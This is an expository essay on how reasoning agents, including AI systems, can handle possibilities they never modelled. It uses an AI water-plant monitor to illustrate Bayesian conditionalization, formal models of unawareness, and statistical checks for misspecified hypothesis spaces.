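# How an AI should expand its hypothesis space when it meets possibilities it never modeled

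## What does it mean to meet a possibility you never modeled?

An agent that reasons with probabilities divides its belief among the possibilities it has thought of, and shifts that belief between them as it gets evidence. Sometimes it comes to consider a possibility it had not thought of before. Economists and philosophers call this awareness growth, and it falls outside the learning rule of Bayesianism, the theory that rational belief comes in degrees and follows the laws of probability. Pettigrew (2022) says in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* that philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities.

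Suppose an AI system monitors a water plant, and an alarm signals low pressure in one stretch of pipe. The monitor has two explanations, a sensor fault and a leak, and assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An engineer then remarks that somebody might or might not have tampered with the equipment, a possibility missing from the monitor's model. The remark is no evidence of tampering, yet it would be odd for the monitor to carry on exactly as before, and it is far from obvious what it should do instead.

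### The standard rule and where it stops

The numbers 0.6 and 0.4 are credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that obey the rules of probability. One rule is that when A and B exclude each other, the credence in "A or B" equals the credence in A plus the credence in B. The monitor's two credences add up to 1 because it assumes that exactly one of its two explanations is true. Those explanations make up its hypothesis space, the set of possibilities to which it assigns credence. Economists call the finest-grained version of such a set the state space. An agent's priors are the credences it holds before it takes a given piece of evidence into account.

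Conditionalization is the rule for moving on from the priors. After learning E, the agent's new credence in any proposition X should equal its old credence in X given E:

new P(X) = P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is above 0.

Suppose the monitor reads a second gauge downstream, which would show low pressure with probability 0.9 if there were a leak and 0.1 if only the first sensor were faulty. It shows low pressure. The monitor's credence was 0.4 in a leak and 0.6 in a sensor fault, so the total probability of this reading was 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42. The new credence in a leak is 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86.

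Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe the rule as conservative because the agent becomes certain of what it has learned and leaves every credence conditional on that unchanged. Aronowitz, in *The Problem of New Theories*, pictures the possibilities as regions of a rectangle with area 1. When the agent learns something, the rule removes the part of the rectangle that the evidence excludes and stretches the rest until the area is 1 again, but it never adds a new region.

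That is the whole difficulty, and it takes two lines to prove. Tampering, as the engineer means it, excludes both an ordinary sensor fault and an ordinary leak. So if the monitor keeps its old total:

P(sensor fault) + P(leak) = 1, hence P(tampering) = 0.

P(tampering | E) = P(tampering and E) / P(E) = 0, for every E the monitor could learn.

The second line holds because "tampering and E" can never be more probable than tampering alone. Romanovskiy (2022) gives this proof in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* and points out that a physicist who followed the rule would have had to give general relativity a credence of 0 on first hearing of it, and keep it there whatever astronomers observed. He adds that someone who has never considered a hypothesis does not even have a credence of 0 in it. Before the engineer spoke, the monitor had no credence in tampering, so conditionalization had no prior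 to work on.

The monitor may not detect this failure. Suppose a camera records a stranger turning a valve. The monitor's old list contains only a sensor fault, with credence 0.6, and a leak, with credence 0.4. The footage would be a freak coincidence under either hypothesis, with a probability of, say, one in a million given a sensor fault and two in a million given a leak. Conditionalization still raises the credence in a leak to (0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1), or about 0.57. The monitor therefore concludes that the pipe is probably leaking, because its list doesn't include an intruder.

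### Unlikely, impossible, unconceived

The monitor's hypotheses did not include tampering at all. Had it merely considered tampering very improbable, strong evidence could still have raised that probability. Suppose it had given tampering a prior of 0.001, divided the rest between the other two hypotheses in their old proportion, and expected tampering to produce such footage half the time. The same recording would then have raised the probability of tampering to more than 0.99.

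A credence of exactly 0 is different, since conditionalization can never raise it. An agent might hold one because it has considered tampering and ruled it out, perhaps after a guarantee that nobody can enter the site. This may be a bad credence, but it is an opinion about tampering, which an agent that has never thought of tampering lacks. Economists who study such cases insist on this distinction. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, give a simple test. If an agent has failed to foresee an event, even being told that "it might or might not happen" can change its decision. The engineer's remark was of this sort. An agent that had already considered tampering and set its credence at 0 would have learned nothing new from it.

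Can an outsider tell the two conditions apart by watching what someone chooses? Burkhard Schipper, an economist, thinks so, and Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, works through the sale of a firm that may or may not face a costly lawsuit. The buyer can sign any of three contracts:

- Under the first, the buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit.
- Under the second, the seller bears it.
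- Under the third, the seller bears it, and the buyer pays the seller something extra if no lawsuit comes.

A buyer who is indifferent between the first contract and the second behaves like someone who gives the lawsuit probability 0, and one who is indifferent between the second and the third behaves like someone who gives probability 0 to there being *no* lawsuit. Nobody with coherent credences can do both, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. So a buyer who is indifferent among all three contracts has not thought of the lawsuit. The test has an obvious weakness, which Schipper acknowledges. Reading a contract that mentions a lawsuit may well make the buyer think of one, and then we learn very little from the buyer's choices. But this problem doesn't seem to affect the example as an account of how being unaware of the lawsuit differs from giving it probability 0.

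The weakness affects only detection: the two conditions still differ when nobody can observe the difference.

The distinction between an unforeseen event and an event with probability 0 also matters in practice. Short-term contracts are attractive partly because the parties can foresee the near future better than the distant future. Dekel and colleagues point out that if unforeseen events were just events with probability 0, the parties would see no cost in leaving them out, and so wouldn't consider this advantage of short contracts. Similarly, an agent that treats every possibility missing from its list as impossible has no reason to be careful about the list's length.

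Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Some cases do involve a missing concept. Early industrialists, for example, could not have reckoned with a global greenhouse effect. But Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, also count oversights as unawareness. On their definition, an agent is aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This broader definition suits AI systems. A monitor might contain a language model trained on many stories about sabotage and still diagnose alarms with a module that recognizes only two causes, neither of them tampering. That monitor is unaware of tampering when it decides how to respond to an alarm.

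### Splitting an old possibility, adding a new one

Suppose that the monitor, before anyone mentions tampering, learns to distinguish a leak in the water main from a leak at a joint. Its list of hypotheses grows from two to three, but this is refinement, because the new hypotheses only divide an old one. Tampering lies outside everything the monitor had considered, so adding it is expansion. Conditionalization covers neither case. After the refinement, the monitor needs credences for the two kinds of leak, and it may have reason to reconsider the 0.4 it gave to leaks as a whole. After the expansion, it must lower some of its old credences to make room for tampering, because they already sum to 1.

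A single observation can lead someone both to divide a possibility they had already considered and to add a new one. Aronowitz imagines finding pears in the fridge and wondering whether a roommate has been shopping. The pears still have their leaves, so perhaps they came from a farm, which splits "pears" into shop pears and farm pears. Perhaps a friend who grows pears has paid a surprise visit, which was not among the original explanations.

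Whether a discovery refines the old possibilities or expands them can depend on what those possibilities meant, and agents are seldom explicit about that. Steele and Stefánsson's main example in *Beyond Uncertainty* is a conservationist who considers releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus and overlooks the chance that the moth will become a pest itself. Discovering this chance refines her original possibilities if they left the matter open, but expands them if she had tacitly assumed the moth was harmless. The water plant example is ambiguous in the same way, because an intruder who drills through a pipe causes a leak in one sense of the word. Here "leak" and "sensor fault" mean accidental ones, so tampering is an expansion.

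### Where the problem came from

In 1954, Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, recognized that his theory fitted an agent who plans for everything at once, which no person can do. He proposed applying it instead to "small worlds", simplified decision problems with a short list of possibilities, but admitted that he could give no criteria for choosing a small world. His approach works as long as the agent meets only possibilities on its original list.

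Scientists do not stay inside a fixed set of hypotheses. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, observed that they often support a new theory with evidence older than the theory. In 1915, Einstein argued for his gravitational equations by explaining an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century before. By then the anomaly had a credence of about 1, and conditioning on something already certain changes nothing, because P(T | E) = P(T) when P(E) = 1. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. The related problem of new theories is how to assign a credence to a theory nobody had formulated before. The monitor faces both problems. When tampering is first proposed, the monitor already assigns a credence of about 1 to the alarm having gone off, so conditionalization cannot count the alarm as evidence for tampering.

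One reply is that a perfect reasoner would have had every theory on its list from the start, so that, in Glymour's words, "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory". Glymour thought this beside the point, because Bayesians wanted to explain how good scientists actually argue. Romanovskiy objects more strongly that scientists could give credences to all possible theories only if they already knew the content of future theories. A theory of reasoning that requires such foreknowledge can't guide anyone, and it would be unfair to blame people for failing to meet its demands.

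In 1992 John Earman considered a different fallback, in which Bayesian rules apply only to the ordinary periods of science between revolutions. But if a revolution is any occasion on which credence moves out of the catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of", then the rules would apply to very little, because "such revolutions occur with monotonous frequency", as Earman writes in a passage Aronowitz quotes.

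Economists approached the problem differently. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) opens with the example that unforeseen contingencies could prevent people from writing the contracts that economic models predict. In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, a rule for awareness growth that keeps the old credences in the same proportions to one another. Philosophers have argued over it since.

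### Why designers of AI systems meet it

Nobody who builds a system for the open world can list everything it will encounter. People who draft contracts and constitutions have long faced the same problem. Dekel and colleagues note that contracts tend to assign broad rights instead of prescribing an action for each event. Drafters leave constitutions vague on purpose, and founders set up firms to decide what to do as matters arise. All of these arrangements rely on someone being there later to notice the gap and use judgment.

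An AI system that acts between inspections may have no such person at hand. The designer should lengthen the list, but a longer list helps only with the possibilities on it. The designer can also tell the system to stop and call an engineer when something unforeseen happens. That is sensible advice, but the monitor in the camera example could not have followed it, because it interpreted the event as a probable leak, which was already on its list. A system that cannot revise its own hypothesis space depends on people to revise it in time.

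The water plant example raises several questions. Could the monitor have worked out from its own errors, before anyone mentioned tampering, that two explanations were too few? Once tampering is on the list, how much credence should it get, and should the odds of a sensor fault to a leak stay at three to two? The monitor's goal may refer to pipes and pressures as its old model described them, and a sufficiently different model might leave that goal without a clear meaning, which AI researchers call an ontological crisis. The engineer who raised tampering was honest, but an intruder could also suggest possibilities, chosen to make the monitor look in the wrong place. After revising its list once, the monitor has reason to suspect that the new list is incomplete too, so something has to stop it from revising the list until the water runs out.

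## How can a formal model represent what an agent has not thought of?

In the standard state-space models that economists use, a state is a complete description of how things might be, and an event is the set of states in which something is true. A model of the plant would list every state it could be in, including those with tampering. "Somebody has tampered with the equipment" is then an event, and so is "the monitor knows that the pipe is leaking". But Dekel and colleagues proved in 1998 that under three mild conditions the event "the monitor is unaware of tampering" can never occur, so the model cannot represent the monitor's blind spot.

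### Why an ordinary list of states fails

Write Ω for the set of all states, K(E) for the event that the monitor knows E, and U(E) for the event that it is unaware of E. The sign ¬ means "not", ∩ means "and", and ∅ is the event that happens in no state. E ⊆ F means that F is true wherever E is. The three conditions, or axioms, are these:

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). If the monitor is unaware of tampering, it doesn't know that there has been tampering, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know.
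- **KU introspection:** KU(E) = ∅. The monitor never knows that it is unaware of tampering in particular, because knowing this would make it aware of tampering.
- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ UU(E). If the monitor is unaware of tampering, it is also unaware of being unaware of tampering.

Standard models add a fourth condition, necessitation: K(Ω) = Ω. Since Ω is true in every state, the agent always knows anything that must be true.

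Now suppose that the monitor is unaware of tampering, T.

1. By AU introspection, it is unaware of U(T).
2. By plausibility, applied to U(T), it does not know that it does not know U(T).
3. By KU introspection, it knows U(T) in no state. "The monitor does not know U(T)" is therefore true in every state, which makes it the event Ω.
4. So the monitor does not know Ω, and this contradicts necessitation.

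In symbols, U(T) ⊆ UU(T) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(T) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅. The monitor is unaware of nothing.

Giving up necessitation doesn't help if we keep monotonicity, the condition that an agent who knows E also knows anything that E implies. Every event implies Ω, so a monitor that doesn't know Ω can't know anything. If it were unaware of tampering, it would not even know that the alarm had sounded. Dekel and colleagues also try a much weaker condition, that an agent aware of some event knows Ω, but the monitor is then aware of either everything or nothing.

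Some economists had hoped to model unawareness as a failure to draw conclusions. Dekel and colleagues test this idea on a story about Dr Watson. If a man breaks in, the dog barks; if a dog breaks in, the cat howls; and if nobody breaks in, there is silence, from which Watson concludes nothing. During the silence he doesn't know that there is a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, so he looks unaware of the possibility. But this happens only when there is no intruder, so in the model "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same event as "there is no intruder". Watson is aware of that event, which means he is aware of his own unawareness of a human intruder.

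This example exposes an assumption that Dekel and colleagues call event sufficiency: if two sentences are true in the same states, an agent who knows one knows the other, and an agent who is aware of one is aware of the other. "The pipe is leaking or it isn't" and "somebody has tampered or nobody has" are both true in every state. The monitor surely knows that the pipe is leaking or it isn't, so by event sufficiency it also knows that somebody has tampered or nobody has. The other assumption, real states, is that every sentence is true or false in every state, including the states the monitor has in mind. But a monitor that has never thought of tampering does not imagine a plant with tampering or a plant without it.

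Some researchers dispute that the theorem rules out standard models. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, attributes the problem to necessitation and argues that a revised version leaves room for unawareness. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the proof needs the three axioms to hold in every state, although we have reason to impose them only in states that represent real situations. To represent that an agent does not know something, these models include a state in which it is false. By steps 1 and 2 above, the unaware monitor does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of tampering. The model therefore needs a state in which the monitor *does* know that it is unaware of tampering. KU introspection fails in that state, but the state serves only to describe the monitor's ignorance. Fritz and Lederman give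 a three-state example in which all the axioms hold in the real state and the agent is still unaware of something.

I find their objection to the original proof convincing, but they also prove a new result that is harder to avoid.

The argument uses two principles: whoever is aware of "not A" is aware of A, and whoever is aware of "A and B" is aware of both A and B. Suppose a monitor is aware of leaks. "The pipe is leaking" is true in the same states as "the pipe is leaking, and somebody has or hasn't tampered", so these are the same event and the monitor is aware of the longer sentence too. By the principle about "and", it is aware of "somebody has or hasn't tampered". That sentence is true in every state, so it is the event Ω. Ω is the negation of ∅, the contradiction, so by the principle about "not" the monitor is aware of ∅. But ∅ is the same event as "a contradiction, and somebody has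 tampered", so the monitor is aware of tampering. The principles need to hold only in the real state.

Fritz and Lederman reply that being "aware" of something can mean attending to it, having the concepts to think of it, or being able to process it. They argue that two of these senses violate the principle that an agent aware of "A and B" is also aware of B, so standard models may still suit those two. But the principle looks right for a diagnostic module with no entry for tampering, because a module that can represent "a leak and tampering" can represent tampering.

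### A list of sentences

One way out is to give up event sufficiency and record which sentences the agent has in mind. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed logics for humans or machines with limited reasoning powers, including one in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In the version they published in 1988, each state comes with a list of the sentences of which the agent is aware. The agent knows a sentence implicitly if it is true in every state the agent can't rule out. It knows the sentence explicitly if, in addition, the sentence is on its list:

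explicit knowledge = implicit knowledge + awareness.

The monitor's list might contain every sentence about leaks and sensor faults and none about tampering. The monitor then knows explicitly that the pipe is leaking or it isn't, but knows only implicitly that somebody has tampered or nobody has. The two sentences are true in the same states, but only the first is on the list.

Such lists are very flexible. A list can contain "A and B" without "B and A", so Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, suggests that lists could even capture the effect of the order of search engine results. Most work on unawareness uses a stricter version, in which an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every basic sentence inside it.

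Implicit knowledge is an awkward notion, though. Schipper compares it to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it. Kubono and Tojo's *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) shows that it can also distort explicit knowledge. In their example, a geometry exam asks whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. One student has not thought of a theorem needed for the proof, but the answer follows from what she implicitly knows, and the question has made her aware of it. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, she explicitly knows the answer, although she can't work it out. Similarly, if the monitor's stored data implied tampering, and tampering implied that there was no ordinary leak, the monitor would count as explicitly knowing that there was no such leak, even though the inference relies on a possibility it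 had never considered. Kubono and Tojo propose treating states as indistinguishable to the agent when they differ only in sentences outside its awareness, and requiring explicit knowledge to hold across those states.

A designer can use a list to state precisely what the monitor overlooks, but only if the designer has already thought of it. The designer has to write down the states with tampering and then leave tampering off the monitor's list. The monitor could not use this model to reason about itself, because reading it would make the monitor aware of tampering.

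### Richer and poorer state spaces

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, whose final version appeared in 2006, give up the assumption of real states instead. They replace the single state space with a lattice, an ordered collection of spaces in which some have a richer vocabulary than others. For the alarm, four spaces are enough:

| What the space can express | Its states |
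|---|---|
| Leaks and tampering | "leak, no tampering"; "no leak, tampering"; "no leak, no tampering" |
| Leaks only | "leak"; "no leak" |
| Tampering only | "tampering"; "no tampering" |
| Neither | one state, in which the alarm has sounded |

A projection links each richer space to the poorer ones by erasing whatever the poorer vocabulary can't express. For example, erasing tampering turns "no leak, tampering" into "no leak". Suppose the true state is "no leak, tampering". The monitor considers only "leak" and "no leak" possible, both in the leaks-only space, and it takes "no leak" to mean a sensor fault because it has no other explanation. An agent is aware of an event if the states it considers possible can express that event, so the monitor is aware of leaks but unaware of tampering.

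The impossibility proof now fails at step 3. The monitor still never knows that it is unaware of tampering. But the statement "the monitor does not know this" is no longer true in every state, because it is neither true nor false in the leaks-only space. The monitor can therefore fail to know that statement and still know everything that is true throughout its own space.

The lattice is particularly useful when several agents are involved. The engineer can see that, in every state of the richest space, the monitor's possibilities lie in the leaks-only space, and so knows that the monitor is unaware of tampering. The leaks-only space and the one below it also form a model that the monitor itself could use, since neither includes tampering. Economists have used lattices to build a theory of games between unaware players. Schipper reports a proof by Halpern and Leandro Rêgo that lattices and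 the stricter kind of list can express the same facts about knowledge and awareness, so the choice between them is largely one of perspective.

Someone must still supply the richest space. *Partially Endogenous State Space Expansion Model of Growing Awareness* (Tada, 2026) uses a lattice to describe agents who revise their outlook when outcomes contradict their predictions. It assumes an "ideal" space that completely describes the world, down to the origin of the universe, and that no agent in the model can see. Projections also require every rich state to have a counterpart in each poorer space, so tampering has to be treated as a kind of "no leak". When the monitor becomes aware of tampering, it experiences an expansion, but the modeler sees a refinement of "no leak".

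### Possibilities built from the agent's own propositions

Steele and Stefánsson construct an agent's set of possibilities from the agent's own perspective. They take a finite set of basic propositions, the simple claims the agent has in mind, and consider every way of assigning true or false to them. They then remove the combinations the agent regards as inconsistent. The remaining combinations make up the agent's set of possibilities.

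The monitor begins with two basic propositions, "sensor fault" and "leak", which give four combinations of truth values. It believes that exactly one proposition is true, so it keeps two combinations. When the engineer adds "tampering", there are eight combinations, and the monitor keeps three.

This construction gives a formal test for the two kinds of awareness growth. Steele and Stefánsson define the length of a possibility as the number of basic propositions that it makes true. In a pure expansion, the number of possibilities rises and none becomes longer. Adding tampering is a pure expansion, since each of the three possibilities makes one proposition true. In a pure refinement, the number rises and at least some possibilities become longer. If the monitor distinguishes leaks in the main from leaks at a joint, "leak" splits into "leak and in the main" and "leak and at a joint", each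 of length two.

Strictly speaking, both changes replace all the old possibilities, because each old possibility assigned truth values to a smaller set of propositions. Steele and Stefánsson therefore describe awareness growth as replacing one possibility space with another. The same sentence can correspond to different possibilities before and after the change. Until the engineer mentions tampering, "there is no leak" covers only a sensor fault. Afterward, it also covers tampering.

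With this model, a designer can describe the monitor's outlook without knowing what the monitor is missing. But the old possibility space doesn't represent the new proposition at all, so the designer can use the model to describe the change after it happens but not to predict it.

### Knowing that something is missing

So far the monitor has been unaware of tampering and has not suspected that its list was incomplete. Under KU introspection, an agent cannot know that it is unaware of tampering in particular, but it can know that it is unaware of something. Schipper borrows the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to a specialist because the specialist may know of diseases the doctor has never heard of.

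Logicians express this awareness of unawareness with a quantifier, a phrase such as "there is some" or "for every". Halpern and Rêgo let quantifiers range over sentences, so that a formula can state:

K(∃x ¬A(x)): the monitor knows that there is some sentence x of which it is not aware.

The quantifiers can range only over sentences that contain no quantifiers. Otherwise "every sentence is true" would be one of the sentences it was about, and there would be no orderly way to define when it was true. An early version of this logic also could not describe an agent that was unsure whether it was missing anything. Halpern and Rêgo corrected this in 2013 by letting the vocabulary vary from state to state. The monitor can now consider one state whose vocabulary is exactly its own and another whose vocabulary contains something more.

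Schipper also describes alternatives, including Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung's logic, which quantifies over objects instead of sentences. It suits a monitor that may have overlooked a valve, but not one that lacks the concept of sabotage. Other logicians leave out quantifiers and add ready-made statements such as "the engineer is aware of everything that the monitor is aware of". A designer could use such statements to describe when a monitor should defer to someone else.

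None of these logics gives the monitor a reason to act differently. In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) start from choice and construct states from acts and their consequences. They use a decision maker's preferences to derive a belief about how likely it is to discover an unknown consequence, and they give such consequences a utility, a number measuring how good or bad they are for the decision maker. Suppose that flushing the pipe has an average utility of 10 if nothing unforeseen happens, and that the monitor gives probability 0.1 to an unknown consequence with utility −50. The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so a monitor that reasoned this way would prefer a safe alternative with utility 6. Neither the monitor nor the modeler needs to know what might go wrong, but the −50 expresses a general attitude to the unknown and carries no information about tampering.

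### Making sense of a new sentence

What happens when an agent that suspected a gap finally hears what was in it? Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, add probabilities to Halpern and Rêgo's logic and fill the gaps with "shadow propositions", which stand in for whatever the agent can't yet articulate. Becoming aware of a sentence means matching its new terms to these stand-ins. The agent proceeds as follows:

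1. It discards every state that has too few shadow propositions to accommodate the new sentence.
2. In each remaining state, it replaces a shadow proposition with the new one. If several shadow propositions could fit, it may make several copies of the state.
3. It gives the copies of a state t a total probability of P(t) / P(C), where C is the set of states that survived step 1.

Suppose the monitor suspected from the start that its list might be incomplete, and believed that gaps in its model were most common along old, badly documented pipes, which leak more often. Before the engineer speaks, its credence is 0.54 in a sensor fault and 0.36 in a leak, still a ratio of three to two. It assigns the remaining 0.10 to a shadow proposition, q.

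| State | Credence before | Credence after hearing of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault, nothing missing | 0.48 | 0 |
| Leak, nothing missing | 0.12 | 0 |
| Sensor fault, q exists but is false | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Leak, q exists but is false | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Neither, q is true | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The remark about tampering rules out the two states in which nothing was missing. The other three had a total credence of 0.40, so the monitor divides the credence of each by 0.40 and replaces q with "tampering". A leak had been less probable than a sensor fault and is now four times as probable. The engineer has not claimed that tampering occurred. The monitor has learned only that its list was incomplete, and it took this to be evidence about the pipe. If the engineer had asserted that there was tampering, Halpern and Piermont would have the monitor first become aware of the sentence and then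 conditionalize on it.

A new sentence can also create uncertainty. Halpern and Piermont describe an agent who considers only one state possible. In that state, one of the agent's two shadow propositions, or vague suspicions, is true and the other is false. A new sentence may express either one. If the agent assigns probability α to the sentence expressing the true one, its credence in the sentence is also α. The old model does not determine α, because before hearing the sentence, the agent could not have asked which suspicion it would express.

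The complete model includes a real state whose description explicitly includes tampering, so only an outsider could write it. The monitor's part of the model contains only shadow propositions, and a designer could build that part without having thought of tampering. The designer would still have to decide how many shadow propositions to include, how probable they are, and how they relate to leaks and faults. If the monitor gives probability 0 to having missed anything, Halpern and Piermont place no constraint on its new credences. This applies to the monitor that divided all its credence between a sensor fault and a leak, because it was certain that its list was complete.

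## How can an AI tell that its hypothesis space is missing something?

A monitor that is certain its list of hypotheses is complete has no reason to look for a missing one, and conditionalizing on new evidence won't make it less certain. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses is true. A Bayesian learner with such a model usually becomes more and more confident in one of the wrong hypotheses.

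### Confident and wrong

Suppose a gauge at the water plant reports every hour whether the pressure is low or normal. Each reading is low with probability 0.8 if there is a leak, and with probability 0.5 if the sensor is faulty. In fact, an intruder keeps opening a valve, and after 900 readings the monitor has seen 600 low and 300 normal.

Each low reading multiplies the odds of a leak to a sensor fault by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each normal reading multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The odds started at 0.4 to 0.6, so they are now

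(0.4 / 0.6) × 1.6^600 × 0.4^300 ≈ 820.

The monitor's credence in a leak is about 0.999. Yet a leak should have produced about 720 low readings.

Conditionalization misses this because it compares the hypotheses only with one another. If every hypothesis had made the readings a million times less probable, the credences would have been the same.

The measure that decides which hypothesis wins is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and a hypothesis h, it is

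D(p‖h) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / h(x)),

summed over the possible observations x. It is 0 when the hypothesis gives every observation its true probability, and it grows as the two come apart. Here it is about 0.049 for a leak and 0.057 for a sensor fault, so the leak wins. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a misspecified learner's credence gathers on a particular set of hypotheses. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, from which the probabilities in this example come, shows that these are the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth.

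Berk also showed that credence need not settle on one hypothesis within that set. Suppose readings would be low with probability 0.75 if there were a leak and 0.25 if the sensor were faulty, but the true probability is 0.5. Both hypotheses are then equally far from the truth, and the odds between them wander at random. The monitor will be nearly certain of a leak at some times and of a sensor fault at others.

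More readings would not help. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) notes that the influence of a poor prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a misspecified model generally does not. The learner's uncertainty estimates also become unreliable. A range to which it assigns 95 percent probability may contain even the best available value much less than 95 percent of the time.

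### When even the closest hypothesis loses

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended Berk's result to much richer models, but such theorems need strong conditions. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that Bayesian inference can go wrong in a very ordinary problem. Their learner had to predict a number from up to 50 inputs, of which only four mattered. All its hypotheses assumed that the random noise was equally large everywhere. But in the data, a coin toss decided whether each point was noisy or had all its inputs and its output equal to exactly zero.

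One hypothesis had the right relation between inputs and output, was wrong only about the noise, and was the closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Yet the learner's credence moved to hypotheses with many irrelevant inputs, and its predictions were bad. The learner recovered only after a great many data points, and it needed many more when there were 100 possible inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs, although experiments can't prove this.

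This happens because a Bayesian learner predicts with an average of its hypotheses, weighted by credence. At the water plant, a learner with credence 5/9 in a leak and 4/9 in a sensor fault predicts low readings with probability exactly 2/3, though both hypotheses are wrong. When the list of hypotheses is long, credence can stay for a long time on individually poor hypotheses because their average gives the data a high probability.

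Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly. They raise the likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data, to a power η, called the learning rate:

new credence ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, tries a range of rates. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and calculates how badly a single hypothesis, drawn at random according to the current credences, would predict the next point. It then picks the rate with the smallest total loss. It scores single hypotheses because their averaged prediction can be good even when individual hypotheses predict badly. In the experiments, SafeBayes did almost as well as the ordinary rule when the model was correct and far better when the model was wrong.

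In one experiment it chose a rate of about 0.4. At that rate, the monitor's credence in a leak after 900 readings would be 0.92 instead of 0.999. This is better, but the credence would still approach 1 with more readings, and the monitor's hypotheses still don't include tampering.

The monitor does better here if it slightly doubts its numbers. Liang describes an example by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz in which agents are slightly unsure how often each signal should occur. Suppose that, within each hypothesis, the monitor reserves 1 percent of its credence for the possibility that low readings occur at some other rate, with all rates equally likely. After 600 low readings out of 900, that possibility explains the data far better than the rates the monitor originally assumed, and it does so equally well for a leak and for a sensor fault. The monitor's credences return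 to 0.4 and 0.6, and it becomes almost certain that its numbers are wrong, though it still doesn't know about the intruder.

### Signs of a gap

The clearest sign is an observation that every hypothesis rules out. If both a leak and a sensor fault imply that a certain valve stays shut, and the monitor detects that it is open, then P(E) = 0 and the monitor cannot update by conditionalization, which would require dividing by zero. But most practical models allow for noise and give every observation some small probability, which is why the monitor could keep updating after the camera recorded a stranger turning a valve.

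Statisticians therefore also look for data that are possible but very improbable under the whole model. Their standard tool is the posterior predictive check:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the current credences.
2. Use it to simulate a set of data as large as the real one.
3. Record some summary of the simulated data, such as the number of low readings.
4. Repeat many times, and see whether the real figure looks typical.

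If the monitor ran 10,000 simulations, about 9,988 would assume a leak and produce around 720 low readings each, nearly always between 680 and 760. The other dozen would assume a sensor fault and produce around 450 each. The standard deviation, a measure of ordinary random variation, is 12 readings for a leak and 15 for a sensor fault. The real count of 600 is therefore ten standard deviations from what either hypothesis predicts, and none of the simulations would come near it.

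Whether a check detects the problem depends on which summary of the data it uses. Suppose the intruder had made 720 readings low, as a leak would, but these were all 450 night readings and only 270 of the 450 daytime ones. A check on the total would find nothing. A check on the daytime readings would fail badly, because a leak would make about 360 of them low, with a standard deviation of 8.5. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) makes the general point that the power to detect misspecification depends on the class of summaries tested. According to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), there is no general way to choose the checks, but subgroups that the model leaves out are a good place to look. Day and night are such subgroups here, and a designer can compare them without having thought of intruders.

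Errors that keep going in the same direction are another sign, even when each one is small. Grünwald and van Ommen divide a learner's actual squared error by the squared error it expects. A ratio above 1 means the learner is overconfident, as theirs was when its model was wrong. An agent can estimate this ratio from its own record of predictions. Engineers have used related signals in robots and language-model agents. A robot can detect when a person's corrections fit no goal the robot can represent, and a language-model agent can monitor whether its hypotheses are adequate.

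A low learning rate can also be a warning sign. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in a longer version of the same paper, say SafeBayes can loosely count as a predictive check, because it picks a rate far below 1 only when credence has failed to concentrate. But when *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) applied a version of SafeBayes to models of networks, it chose a rate below 1 for every real network tested. If an agent gets a rate below 1 for all its models, it can't tell from that fact which one most needs attention.

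A failed check also doesn't show what caused the failure. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide to fitting models with simulators, lists both misspecification and too little training data as possible causes. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a failure may give little guidance on how to build a better model. The monitor can tell from the count of 600 that something is wrong with "leak" and "sensor fault", but the count doesn't point to an intruder.

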